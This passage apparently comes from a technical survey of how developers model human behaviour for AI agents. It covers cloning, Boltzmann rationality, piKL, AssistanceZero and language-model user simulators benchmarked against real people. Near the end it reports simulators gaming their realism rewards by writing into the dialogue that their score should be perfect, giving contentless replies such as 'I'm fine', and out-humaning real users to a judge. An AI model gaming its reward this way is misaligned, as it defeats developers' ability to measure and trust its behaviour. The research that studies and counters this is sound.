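Developers can look for missing situations and collect more data on them, preferably from people using a recent version of the agent. The DeepMind team tried this with requests to build a tower. They first recorded 55,000 episodes of people giving such requests to the cloned agent, and raters marked where it made progress or mistakes. An agent trained with this feedback did better, and the team recorded another 66,000 episodes with the improved agent. After the second round, the agent scored higher than people on the tower-building test.

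The team used these data to improve the reward model, not a human model, but the experiment shows that targeted collection can work and how much work it can take. The 121,000 episodes covered a single kind of request, and the whole 2020 collection was only about five times as large. If each episode lasted five minutes, as the team's episodes usually did, they took about 10,000 hours of play. Raters also had to mark the recordings, and across the whole project they placed 5.1 million marks on 364,690 episodes.

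Asking users to report an agent's failures is cheaper but catches fewer of them. In *Many Episode Learning in a Modular Embodied Agent via End-to-End Interaction* (Sun, Carlson and colleagues, 2022), online workers gave 22,685 commands to an agent in a world made of blocks. Their reports that the agent had misunderstood a command were correct 89% of the time, but they reported only an estimated 43% of the misunderstandings. Some workers also tried to get paid without doing the task properly, so the researchers added qualifying questions and bonuses, and barred workers who repeatedly did poorly.

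Sun and colleagues at first retrained the agent's language module only on new commands it had misunderstood. This caused what they call feedback effects, so they switched to using all the commands, including those the agent had handled correctly.

Choosing data by outcome can distort a human model in a similar way. Suppose 700 of 1,000 users answer a clarifying question and 300 leave. A developer interested in failures keeps all 300 conversations in which the user left, but only 100 of the others. A model fitted to this selection predicts that 25% of users will answer. With the rewards used earlier, 10 for an answer and 6 for replying at once, asking appears to earn an average of 2.5 instead of the true 7. The agent therefore learns not to ask. The developer can avoid this by collecting more conversations in which the assistant asks a question and keeping all of them, whatever the user does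 next.

The most useful situations can be the hardest to record safely. A robot car has to attempt merges before it can reliably predict whether drivers will make room. Swamy and colleagues note that collecting data while a robot is still learning can be prohibitively expensive or dangerous. A chat assistant usually risks much less by asking an unusual question, though a user who finds it annoying may leave.

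## Fitting the human model: methods and typical errors

Once developers have recordings, they choose what kind of model to fit. Some models assume that people pursue a known goal and make random mistakes. Others copy the recorded actions without assuming anything about goals, and some combine the two.

### People as noisy optimisers

Reward-based models start from what a person is trying to achieve. Let Q(s, b) be the total reward the person can expect after taking action b in situation s. The most common model of this kind, Boltzmann rationality, makes the probability of each action proportional to the exponential of its value:

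H(b | s) = exp(β · Q(s, b)) / Σ over b′ of exp(β · Q(s, b′))

The number β controls how reliably the person chooses the best action. At β = 0 all actions are equally likely, and as β grows, the probability of the best action approaches 1. Suppose a commuter can take route A, worth 9, route B, worth 10, or route C, worth 8. With β = 1, the probabilities are 24% for A, 67% for B and 9% for C.

If the developer knows the reward, only β has to be fitted, so a few recordings are enough. The model also transfers to a new kitchen or road, because the developer can recalculate Q there. Swamy and colleagues' theory-of-mind driver model had the same advantage. If the reward is unknown, inverse reinforcement learning can estimate it from behaviour.

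### Behaviour cloning, with and without memory

Behaviour cloning needs no reward. Maximising the likelihood of the recorded actions is the same as minimising their average loss, called the cross-entropy loss:

loss(θ) = −(1/n) · Σᵢ log H(bᵢ | sᵢ; θ)

A loss of 1.89 means that the model typically gave the person's actual action a probability of exp(−1.89), or about 15%. ("Typically" here refers to the geometric mean, which a few very low probabilities can drag down a long way.)

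The formula uses only the current situation. A recurrent model also uses what happened earlier:

H(bₜ | s₁, b₁, s₂, b₂, …, sₜ; θ)

A recurrent network processes the situations in order and keeps a running summary of them as a list of numbers. The summary can reflect how skilled the person seems, which side they usually pass on, or what they were just doing. Carroll and colleagues' clone had no such memory.

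### piKL: a clone corrected by search

Clones tend to play worse than strong players, who plan several moves ahead. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, addressed this by adding planning to a clone. Their method, piKL, simulates what would follow each action to estimate its value Q, and then adjusts the clone's probabilities. With C for the clone, the formula is

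H(b | s) ∝ C(b | s) · exp(Q(s, b) / λ)

where ∝ means that one divides by the sum over all actions, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

The formula is the solution to a trade-off. Suppose a player wants a high average value but pays a penalty for departing from the clone:

maximise Σ over b of H(b | s) · Q(s, b) − λ · KL(H, C)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. Here it is the average of log(H/C) over actions drawn from H. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one action to another doesn't increase the objective, so Q − λ · log(H/C) must be the same for every action. Solving for H gives the piKL formula.

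The penalty dominates when λ is large, so the model stays close to the clone, but as λ shrinks the model increasingly picks the action with the highest search value. For example, suppose the clone plays action A 80% of the time and action B 20%, and the search values A at 1 and B at 2. The odds of B against A are then 0.25 · exp(1/λ), so the model plays B about 22% of the time at λ = 10, 40% at λ = 1 and 97% at λ = 0.2. If the clone gave every action the same probability, piKL would reduce to Boltzmann rationality with β = 1/λ.

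Jacob and colleagues found that a moderate amount of search often improved both the model's strength and its predictions of human moves. In chess, a clone of players rated 1900 to 1999 predicted 53.2% of their moves. Adding search raised this to 54.3% at the best setting, but lowered it to 52.4% when the pull towards the clone was weakest (the smallest λ). For professional Go players, the corresponding figures were 57.8%, 58.5% and 57.1%. Some settings predicted people better than the clone did and also beat it in more than 90% of games. In Diplomacy, a seven-player board game, piKL with λ = 0.1 predicted people about as well as the clone and scored 1.4 times as much.

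The gain in chess was largest for the strongest players, which fits the idea that stronger players plan more. The method needs a simulator and a reward to search with, and both are available in board games but in few conversations.

### How small mistakes compound

A clone can predict recorded behaviour well and still go wrong when it acts for itself, because its own mistakes lead it into unfamiliar situations. Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that the resulting total error can grow with the square of the task's length.

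Suppose a task has T steps, each costing between 0 and 1. Let eₜ be the clone's error rate at step t in situations from the recordings, and ε the average of these rates, so that e₁ + e₂ + … + e_T = εT. Until its first mistake, the clone is in a situation that a person would also have reached. The chance that the first mistake comes at step t is therefore at most eₜ. After that the clone may be somewhere the recordings never covered, and in the worst case every remaining step costs 1. A first mistake at step t then costs at most T − t + 1, which is never more than T. Adding up the possibilities gives

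extra cost ≤ Σₜ eₜ · (T − t + 1) ≤ T · Σₜ eₜ = εT²

For ε = 0.01 and T = 100, the bound allows 100 units of extra cost. If each mistake affected only the step on which it happened, the total would be εT, or 1.

With these numbers the bound excludes nothing, since the total loss over 100 steps can't exceed 100. A clone would reach it only by always making a mistake on the first step and never recovering. If the 1% error rate applied equally to every step, a clone that never recovered would lose about 37 units on average. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites a sequence-prediction example whose formula gives about 29 mistakes for the same ε and T. Both figures are well below the worst case of 100 but far above 1.

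The added cost depends heavily on whether the clone can recover from its mistakes. If no single mistake can add more than u to the total cost, Ross and colleagues prove that the added cost is at most uεT, which is 5 units in the example when u = 5. Here ε is the error rate in the situations the clone itself reaches, which an ordinary test on held-out recordings doesn't measure.

The cloned cooks that kept walking into each other had probably compounded their errors in this way. People seldom stand face to face for long, so the recordings showed little of how to get out of that position. The rule that made a stuck cook act at random gave it an artificial way to recover. Without the rule, the agent would have spent part of its training learning to work with a partner that never moved.

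### One model for many people

Most developers pool everyone's recordings and fit one model to them. Suppose half of an assistant's users always answer clarifying questions and the other half never do. A model without memory will predict a 50% chance of an answer each time, which is correct for the first question. But someone who has answered once will certainly answer again. With the rewards used earlier, asking such a user a second question would earn 10, but the expected reward under the model's prediction is only 5. The assistant would therefore reply at once, for a reward of 6.

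Averaging can also distort skill. Suppose each of many chess players finds the right move 80% of the time, and their mistakes are scattered over many other moves. The right move is then always the most common one, so a model that plays the most probable move never errs, although each player errs 20% of the time. Jacob and colleagues report that clones of weaker players appear to outplay those players, because averaging removes individual mistakes. Clones of strong players play worse than the players they copy, because the clones' lack of planning matters more at that level.

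A recurrent model can reduce the problem by inferring during a game what kind of person it is playing with. Some partner models instead include an explicit hidden variable for style. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used piKL with a range of values of λ to produce partners of different strengths who all followed human conventions. Varying λ changes how well the simulated partners play, but two equally skilled people can have quite different habits.

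### Habits that a noise model misses

Boltzmann rationality treats each mistake as independent of earlier ones. If the commuter from the earlier example takes route A four days in a row, the model still gives A a probability of 24% on the fifth day. The formula depends only on the current situation and the values of the actions, so when the reward is known, past choices can't change the prediction. But people repeat mistakes out of habit or because they don't know a better way.

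Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, proposed assigning probabilities to whole policies instead of single choices:

p(π) ∝ exp(β · J(π))

Here π is a policy, meaning a complete way of behaving, and J(π) is the average total reward it earns. Policies that earn more reward are more probable, but each person keeps to one policy. We can therefore use Bayes' rule to update the probability that someone follows each policy as we observe their actions.

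For the commuter, suppose there are three possible habits, one for each route, with initial probabilities of 24%, 67% and 9%. People follow their habit on 90% of days and take each of the other routes on 5%. The model first gives route A a probability of about 26%. This rises to about 78% after one day on route A and to almost exactly 90% after four.

A real task has too many policies to list, so Laidlaw and Dragan represented them with a neural network that takes the situation and a list of random numbers as input. Each list makes the network behave like a different person. They trained the network to earn reward while keeping these behaviours as varied as possible. Then they generated thousands of simulated games and trained a second network to predict the next action from the game so far. They needed no recordings of people because they knew the reward.

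The Boltzmann Policy Distribution was tested against other models on Carroll and colleagues' recordings from three of the *Overcooked* kitchens. Boltzmann rationality and a self-play agent predicted people's actions no better than random guessing. The Boltzmann Policy Distribution did nearly as well as a behavioural clone trained on recordings from the same kitchen, although it could learn about the player only from the current game, which lasted less than three minutes. In one kitchen, a player took the same poor action whenever a certain situation arose. The Boltzmann Policy Distribution learned to predict that action, while Boltzmann rationality kept predicting the better one.

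Laidlaw and Dragan also trained agents with each human model and paired these agents with a proxy human. Agents trained with the policy distribution did consistently better than those trained with Boltzmann rationality, and nearly as well as those trained with a clone. Giving the agents a memory of their partner's actions made little difference. This is surprising, since adapting to a partner's habits should be the method's main benefit. Laidlaw and Dragan suggest agents with memory may have been harder to train.

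The method still assumes that people are fairly close to optimal and that the developer knows their goal. Both assumptions are reasonable in a cooking game, but a user who asks an assistant for help with an essay may have a goal that nobody has written down.

### Eight models of people building houses

Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) compared several of these methods on one task in *AssistanceZero*, then tested the result with real people. They studied an assistance game, in which a person and an assistant act in the same environment and share a reward that depends on a goal only the person knows.

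In their version, the person builds a house in the video game *Minecraft* from a blueprint that the assistant can't see. The building area measures 11 by 10 by 10 blocks. The pair gains a point for every correct placement or removal of a block and loses a point for every incorrect one. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, so the assistant has to infer the plan from what the person does.

The human data were small, just 18 recorded episodes from five people. In half of them the person built alone, and in the other half an experienced player helped without seeing the blueprint. The two could watch each other but not talk. Laidlaw and colleagues built eight human models:

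- Two models learned to build by reinforcement learning alone. One used PPO with a bonus for varied actions, which approximates Boltzmann rationality, and the other used AlphaZero, which combines learning with search.
- Three recurrent clones learned from the solo episodes, the assisted episodes or both.
- Three piKL models added search to these clones.

The table gives each model's cross-entropy loss on real people's actions and the share of a house it completed when building alone.

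| Human model | Loss, person alone | Loss, person with assistant | Built after 5 minutes | After 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 12.24 | 96% | 99% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 6.52 | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Clone, solo episodes | 2.11 | 2.15 | 13% | 30% | 58% |
| Clone, assisted episodes | 2.13 | 2.06 | 18% | 40% | 71% |
| Clone, all episodes | 1.89 | 1.99 | 17% | 41% | 71% |
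| piKL, solo episodes | 2.18 | 2.37 | 40% | 66% | 82% |
| piKL, assisted episodes | 2.25 | 2.29 | 42% | 74% | 92% |
| piKL, all episodes | 1.98 | 2.20 | 44% | 75% | 91% |
| Real people | – | – | 42% | 80% | 95% |

The clone trained on all episodes was the best predictor, but it took ten minutes to complete as much of a house as people completed in five. Laidlaw and colleagues think small prediction errors accumulated as it built. The piKL model based on the same clone kept close to the human pace throughout, but it predicted slightly less well, so selecting on accuracy alone would have meant choosing the clone.

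The two models without human data failed in the opposite way. They nearly finished the house in the time people took to build 42% of it, and they predicted people's actions very badly. The PPO model did worse than guessing uniformly at random among the game's more than 20,000 possible actions, which would give a loss of about 10. Its loss was this high because it was often confident about actions that people didn't take.

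Memory reduced the clones' loss. On solo building, the loss rose from 1.89 to 2.13 without the recurrent layers, and to 2.40 without the person's previous action as an input. Neither change made the clone build much faster or slower, so the loss and the building speed were again measuring different things.

The match in speed was partly a result of tuning. Laidlaw and colleagues tried three strengths of the pull towards the clone, using a search setting that acts as λ. With the strongest pull, the model had a loss of 1.91 but completed only 65% of a house in ten minutes. With the weakest, it had a loss of 2.28, completed 82%, and got well ahead of people in the first few minutes. They chose the middle setting partly because its speed resembled that of real people. Still, that one setting matched the human pace fairly well at every point from 3 to 20 minutes, which tuning a single number doesn't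 guarantee.

### From the human models to a working assistant

Training an assistant for this game was difficult even with the human model fixed. The best of many versions trained with PPO built 7% of the house and reduced the simulated person's actions from 200 to 191. Early in training, most blocks the assistant placed were wrong, so it learned to place hardly any. Laidlaw and colleagues' algorithm, AssistanceZero, learns to predict the blueprint and the person's next action, and uses these predictions to search for good actions. With a clone as the partner, its assistant built 27% of the house and cut the person's actions to 158.

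They then trained an assistant with each of the eight human models and tested every assistant with all eight, for 100 episodes per pair. Assistants trained with the piKL models did best overall, measured by how much of the house was finished and how much work they saved. Those trained with the PPO and AlphaZero models did worst. This supports using piKL, but three of the eight test partners were also piKL models, which somewhat favoured assistants trained with that family.

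In the final study, 16 participants each built one house five times. The first attempt was for practice. They then built it once alone, once with the AssistanceZero assistant, once with an assistant trained by imitation, and once with an expert human player. The order varied between participants to balance out the effects of practice. The imitation assistant had learned first from 10,000 houses built by a clone and then from the recordings of the experienced helper. Participants didn't know which assistant they had.

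Participants rated the AssistanceZero assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for the imitation assistant and 4.0 for the human expert. They also needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than when they worked alone. Several were impressed by how it handled corrections. When a person removed one or two misplaced blocks, the assistant often removed the rest.

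These results show that 18 recordings can be enough to train a useful assistant when the task is simple to simulate and score, but not that piKL was necessary. No assistant trained with a plain clone was tested with real people, and the imitation assistant was trained by an entirely different method, so comparing it with the piKL-trained assistant doesn't isolate the effect of piKL. The evidence that piKL is a better training partner than a plain clone comes from the simulated cross-tests.

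### When recordings are scarce

Another way to make do with a small dataset is to give the clone a better starting point. A neural network normally starts with random settings, so it behaves at random and must learn from the recordings both how to do the task and how people differ from experts. In *Optimal Behavior Prior*, Yang, Carroll and Dragan (2022) first trained a network by self-play until it was good at the task, then trained it further on human data. They reasoned that people's behaviour is usually closer to optimal than to random, so the network has less to learn from the recordings.

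They tested the idea on about 10¹³ possible *Overcooked* kitchens, too many for hand-chosen inputs like Carroll and colleagues' 64 numbers, so the network received the full state of the kitchen as 910 numbers. The data came from a simulated human that played one game with a copy of itself in each of 40 kitchens. Half of the games were kept for testing.

In five new kitchens, an ordinary clone never delivered a soup. The clone that started from self-play earned rewards much closer to the simulated human's, yet the two clones had almost the same cross-entropy loss. The ordinary clone achieved its low loss mainly by overestimating how often the human would wait, since waiting made up about 55% of the human's actions. Even a model that uses no information about the kitchen can reduce its loss from 1.79, the value for uniform guessing, to about 1.41 by assigning a probability of 55% to waiting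 and 9% to each of the other five actions.

Agents trained with the better clones also scored highest with the simulated human in almost all the kitchens, though sometimes by slim margins. Agents trained with the ordinary clone did worse than self-play agents, which were trained without a human model. Yang and colleagues also tried freezing all but the last layer of the self-play network before adding the human data. This helped slightly, mostly in the harder kitchens.

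No real people took part, and the simulated human suited the method well because it followed much the same strategy as the self-play agent and differed mainly in speed. The method would probably help less with people who misunderstand the task or follow a different convention, because the self-play network would be a poor starting point for modelling them.

### Errors about what people want

In inverse reinforcement learning, an error in the human model leads to an error about what the person wants. The assistant in the *Minecraft* game could make a similar error whenever it inferred the blueprint from the person's actions.

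Suppose someone chooses tea over coffee 73% of the time. Under Boltzmann rationality with β = 1, tea must be worth about 1 unit more to them than coffee. If the person is more erratic, with β = 0.5, the true difference is about 2 units. Assuming β = 1 would then halve the estimated difference, although tea would still rank above coffee.

Systematic errors can be more misleading. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of a short-sighted person in a grid of squares who walks to a small reward nearby because they don't plan far enough ahead to consider a larger, more distant one. Under a model that assumes Boltzmann rationality, this choice implies that the nearby reward can't be much smaller than the distant one. In simulations, wrongly assuming Boltzmann rationality reduced the accuracy of the estimates far more than the irrationality itself did. When the model correctly described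 how a person was irrational, their behaviour could still reveal a good deal about their goals.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied how accurate the human model has to be. They found that when actions are continuous, such as steering angles, an arbitrarily small error in modelling a person's behaviour can, in the worst case, lead to a very large error in the inferred goal.

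Suppose a recording contains a steering angle of exactly 12.3 degrees, and a driver heading for the station slightly favours angles very close to 12.3. The interval is so narrow that this quirk hardly changes the driver's overall behaviour. But fitting by likelihood uses only the probability density at the recorded angle, which the quirk makes much higher for a driver heading for the station. Using a model without the quirk may therefore lead to a different inferred destination. The example is contrived, since the quirk has to fall exactly on the recorded action, and Hong and colleagues consider such cases unlikely in practice.

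Under a further assumption they prove a reassuring result. Write w for the numbers that describe what the person wants, ŵ for the estimate, and D for the average KL divergence between the person's behaviour and the model in the situations the person visits. Then

average of |ŵ − w|² ≤ (2/c) · D

The constant c is larger when actions reveal more about w. Because the left side is squared, reducing D to a quarter of its value halves the bound on the typical error in ŵ. The assumption of strong log-concavity roughly means that as the reward for something rises, an action that has become less attractive doesn't become more attractive again. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem where this plausible-sounding assumption fails.

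Experiments tested the result in grid worlds and in *Lunar Lander*, a game in which the player steers a falling spacecraft to a landing pad. The simulated players misjudged the controls or the effects of chance, were short-sighted, or were still learning. In each case, small errors in the human model produced small errors in the inferred goal.

For a more realistic test, Hong and colleagues recorded ten people playing *Lunar Lander* and trained a clone on the combined recordings. People tended to underestimate gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. Under a model that assumes near-optimal play, these crashes can look like a preference about where to land. The researchers treated the clone as the true human and inferred the position of the landing pad using a series of models, from a near-optimal player to the clone itself. The estimates improved steadily as the models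 came closer to the clone.

This is encouraging, but each model in the series was a mixture of the near-optimal player and the correct human model, so each step brought it closer to the correct one. A developer who improves a human model's average accuracy has no such guarantee. The improvement may come from better predictions of routine actions that reveal little about the person's goal, while predictions of the few most revealing actions are still wrong.

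## Language models as simulated users

To model a cook or a driver, developers need recordings of the task or at least a known reward. A large language model has already learned from an enormous amount of human writing, so it can play the user in a task that nobody has recorded. But developers have since trained most of these models to play the opposite role, the assistant.

### Building a simulated user

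The simplest way to simulate a user is with a role-playing prompt. The developer gives a general language model a goal that the assistant can't see, adds the conversation so far, and asks for the user's next message. A prompt in *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) also includes the user's demographics and an instruction to reply with a fixed keyword once the goal is satisfied.

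Developers can add a persona to a simulator's prompt. One of Suh and colleagues' prompts describes a typical user who sometimes makes mistakes and puts in little effort. *SimulatorArena* (2025), which draws on 909 real conversations, found that simulators given a user profile wrote more human-like messages than those given a plain prompt.

A simulation can also begin with part of a real conversation. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, the first message comes from a real user and the simulator writes the rest. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), which simulates people who use coding agents, gives the simulator a recorded session that stops just before one of the user's replies, then compares the simulator's reply with the user's. In a harder version, the simulator writes three replies in a row, so its own earlier messages become part of the conversation.

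The remaining method is to fine-tune a model on the user's side of real conversations, as Suh and colleagues did. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) made UserLM the same way in *Flipping the Dialogue*. Each user message became one training example, and a further example taught the model when to end the conversation. About 344,000 WildChat conversations produced just over a million examples.

GPT-4o wrote a statement of each user's goal, and the researchers deliberately kept these statements general. A developer can't direct the simulator to a particular task without giving it a goal, but a simulator that receives every detail mostly repeats those details.

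The larger version, UserLM-8B, had a perplexity of 4.3 on held-out conversations, compared with 21.4 for an assistant based on the same underlying model. This means that UserLM-8B typically gave the actual next token (a word or part of a word) a probability of 1/4.3, or about 23%, while the assistant gave it about 5%.

### Why a helpful assistant makes an unusually helpful user

Assistants learn to give complete, orderly answers and to go along with the other person's suggestions, whereas users often reveal what they want gradually and need some stubbornness to get it. Naous and colleagues found that assistants still behaved like assistants even when the prompt told them to spread information over several messages, keep the messages short and make occasional typos.

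In one test, the simulated user asked a multiple-choice question, and the assistant said it didn't know and asked the user for the answer. A person who needed the answer would be unlikely to know it, but GPT-4o, playing the user, tried to answer about 61% of the time, compared with 6% for UserLM-8B. When the assistant suggested a different topic, GPT-4o kept to its original goal in 71% of conversations and UserLM-8B in 95%. GPT-4o also hardly ever ended a conversation at the point where the real user had.

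A more capable assistant could be a worse simulated user. When playing the user, GPT-4o-mini avoided answering its own question about 80% of the time, roughly twice as often as the larger GPT-4o.

The assistant's score depended heavily on which model simulated the user. GPT-4o scored 74.6% on a set of mathematics and programming tasks when GPT-4o also played the user, and 57.4% when UserLM-8B did. Naous and colleagues consider the lower figure more realistic. But UserLM-8B conveyed only about 76% of the information in its goal, compared with about 85% for GPT-4o, and it often added demands of its own. An assistant can't solve a problem without the details, and the experiment included no human users, so it can't show which score is closer to how the assistant would perform with them.

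### The same 165 tasks with people and with simulators

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) made the missing comparison in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, using τ-bench, a test in which an agent handles customers' requests to an airline or a shop. The customer works from written instructions, such as to book a one-way flight from New York to Seattle. The agent can look things up in a database and must follow company policies.

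The study recruited 451 adults in the United States to play the customers in 165 tasks, with three conversations per task. Each participant then filled in a survey about the agent. 31 language models also played the same customers. GPT-5.2 was the agent in every conversation.

The researchers compared the customers' behaviour on four measures:

- **Communication style** covers features such as message length, politeness and the use of dashes.
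- **Information** covers how much the customer writes, how much of it comes in the first two messages, and how many order numbers and other identifiers it contains.
- **Clarification** covers how often the customer sounds unsure or certain, asks questions or pushes back.
- **Error reaction** covers frustration, accusations and changes of approach.

Each measure combines several features, which software counted by matching words and patterns. If M is the simulator's value for a feature and H is the human value, the score is

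score = 100 · 2 · min(M, H) / (M + H)

GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages, compared with 15.3% for people, which gives a score of about 48. Messages of three words or fewer made up 1.0% of GPT-4o's messages and 29.0% of people's, which gives a score of about 7. The score for a measure is the average of the scores for its features.

Calibration compares how often the agent succeeds with the simulator and with people. The researchers sorted the tasks into five levels of difficulty and averaged the gaps:

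calibration error = Σ over levels of (share of tasks at that level) · |success with simulator − success with people|

Suppose there were only two difficulty levels. On 100 easy tasks, the agent succeeds 90% of the time with the simulator and 80% with people. On 65 hard tasks, it succeeds 60% of the time with the simulator and 40% with people. The error, weighted by the number of tasks at each level, is then (100/165) · 0.10 + (65/165) · 0.20, or about 0.14.

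The final component compares the simulators' survey ratings with people's. The User-Sim Index averages all six components on a scale from 0 to 100, with calibration scored as 100 · (1 − error).

| Customer | Style | Information | Clarification | Reaction | Calibration error | Ratings | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 0.081 | 97.4 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 0.119 | 74.3 | 76.0 |
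| GPT-4o | 31.5 | 84.4 | 74.6 | 72.4 | 0.096 | 73.7 | 71.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.4 | 71.2 | 50.8 | 48.9 | 0.081 | 72.7 | 60.3 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 32.6 | 71.9 | 46.6 | 44.9 | 0.139 | 73.4 | 59.2 |
| CoSER-8B (fine-tuned) | 37.8 | 71.5 | 71.6 | 69.9 | 0.109 | 63.3 | 67.2 |
| UserLM-8B (fine-tuned) | 30.8 | 50.8 | 56.8 | 80.0 | 0.140 | 67.4 | 62.0 |
| HumanLM-opinion (fine-tuned) | 30.1 | 19.5 | 38.5 | 50.7 | 0.192 | 61.6 | 46.9 |

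The score of 92.7 in the row for people comes from comparing the three groups of participants with one another, so it is a practical ceiling. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, reached 76.0. The components matter because a simulator can match people on one and not on another. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was as well calibrated as people but behaved very differently from them.

Most general-purpose simulators made the agent's work easier. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. In one task, the agent asked a customer returning an air purifier for a name, a postcode and, if possible, an order number. The person typed only a name and postcode, and needed eight messages to finish. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, wrote full sentences, explained that it didn't remember the order number, and finished in three. In another task, the agent opened the wrong flight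 reservation. The person wrote "Wrong reservation" twice, whereas GPT-4o apologised and told the agent to add three bags to a reservation that didn't match the trip.

Simulators also rated the agent more favourably than people did in the survey. GPT-5.1's ratings of the agent's human-likeness were higher than people's by 55% of the scale. The benchmark's automatic grade, which checks whether the final database matches the expected one, did not reliably reflect people's opinions either. People considered the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the benchmark marked as failures.

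More capable models weren't reliably more realistic. Claude Opus 4 scored well below Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model that reached 69.5. More capable models tended to score higher only in the GPT family.

The low scores of the fine-tuned simulators are more surprising. UserLM-8B gave nearly twice as many identifiers per message as people did, and it sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent. The agent succeeded less often with all four simulators than with people, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the simulators' trouble following complicated instructions, not to greater realism. UserLM-8B had learned from short, general goals, so the detailed instructions in τ-bench were probably unfamiliar. This also strengthens the doubt about the 57.4% score.

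A more detailed prompt didn't solve the problem. On 50 of the tasks, the researchers told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, push back and show frustration. The share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human 11%. But expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the human 6%, and signs of emotion became rarer. The index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. *SimulatorArena* had more success with profiles, perhaps because the profiles described different users instead of giving every simulated user the same instructions.

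The participants were playing a role too, and a customer who has really lost money may be less patient than they were. The researchers also used GPT-5 to remove conversations in which participants seemed careless. In a check of 51 conversations, GPT-5 rejected 15, but a researcher considered 6 of those acceptable. If the filter was more likely to keep tidy conversations, real customers may differ from the simulators even more than the index suggests.

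### Matching the average without matching the response

The four behavioural measures compare averages, so a simulator that objects as often as people do, but at the wrong moments, could still score well. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) tested for this by having simulators continue WildChat conversations from the same point as the real user. It compared replies after the assistant challenged a user's view with replies after the assistant endorsed one.

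The main GPT simulator varied its rate of pushback far less than real users did, and tended to restate its request instead of objecting. Its objections depended much more on the assistant's accuracy than on whether the assistant disagreed with the user. It even corrected the view it was supposed to hold. Another GPT simulator and two Claude simulators behaved more like real users.

The simulator acts on knowledge that the user it simulates doesn't have, which is a separate problem from excessive politeness. Examples of real users' replies didn't help, but a prompt that limited the simulator's knowledge restored the effect of disagreement. An assistant that practises with a simulated user who knows too much may get little experience with people who are confidently mistaken.

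### OdysSim: training on many kinds of human behaviour

In *ODYSSIM*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) tried to fix the problem with broader training data. They combined 62 public datasets, including chats, online discussions and psychology experiments, into a collection of 21.4 million interactions. Many of these had no description of the speaker, so a language model wrote one from only the first 60% of the conversation, to avoid giving away how it ended.

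The team first trained a model with 8 billion parameters on this collection, then used reinforcement learning to train a separate specialist model for each of 23 tasks, such as writing a user's next message or predicting a fictional character's decision. Finally, the team trained the original model on the specialists' best answers.

The result, OSim-8B, averaged 64.6 on the 23 tasks, about the same as GPT-5.5 (65.2) and Claude Opus 4.7 (65.5). This is impressive for such a small model, although it had been trained on tasks of these kinds. Simulating the τ-bench customers was a harder test because nothing like them was in its training data. OSim-8B scored 75.4 on the User-Sim Index, just below DeepSeek-V3.1, while an ordinary assistant of the same size scored 71.4.

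OSim-8B's reaction score was 93.2, almost the same as people's 93.5. But that measure counts signs of frustration and changes of approach anywhere in the conversation, so a high score doesn't show that these reactions come after the agent's mistakes. Its calibration error was 0.255, more than twice DeepSeek-V3.1's, so OSim-8B would be a poor guide to how often the agent succeeds with people.

It is also unclear how much the broad collection helped. A model trained by reinforcement learning from an ordinary assistant, without the 21.4 million interactions, averaged 66.0 on the 23 tasks. Naous and colleagues had found that an assistant was a worse starting point than a model without assistant training, but they used only supervised learning.

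### Rewards for realism, and how simulators gamed them

Reinforcement learning needs a score for realism, and a simulator can raise its score without becoming more realistic. Zhou and colleagues saw this happen while training the specialists. In a task where a language model judged social conversations, the simulator wrote into the dialogue that its relationship score should be perfect. The researchers used a second language model to detect such remarks and penalised them, which reduced them from 20–25% of conversations to almost none.

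In other tasks, the judge subtracted points for each mistake, so the simulator learned to write replies such as "I'm fine", which contain little that could be wrong. The team replaced the count of mistakes with a broader rubric, and in some tasks also rewarded replies that resembled the real ones in length and wording.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, rewarded the simulator when a judge couldn't tell it from a person. The judge, a language model, saw examples of a user's earlier writing and two possible replies, one real and one simulated. It gave a score s from 1, if the real reply seemed more likely to be the person's, to 7, if the simulated one did. The reward was

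r = (min(s, 5) − 1) / 6

A score of 4 gives a reward of 0.5, and scores of 5, 6 and 7 all give about 0.67. The researchers capped the reward because simulators in early runs had learned to seem more human to the judge than the real users did.

Next, 360 people tried to pick out the real reply. They chose the simulated reply 57% of the time in chats and 50% in Reddit discussions. People would choose a perfect imitation half the time, so the chat result may mean that the simulated replies matched people's expectations of human writing better than the real ones did. The test covered only single replies, whereas many of the faults in the customer-service study appear over a whole conversation.

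*PersonaForge* (2026) tested whole conversations. Judges took 72% of its simulated sessions to be human, compared with 75% of real ones. But the test used only 16 sessions of each kind, and the researchers had matched the number of messages and standardised the formatting, which removed some of the usual clues that a session is simulated.

*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) also points out that a simulator rewarded only for fooling a judge does best by always giving the single most human-sounding reply. Each message may then be convincing even though all the simulated users sound alike.

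### A judge that keeps learning

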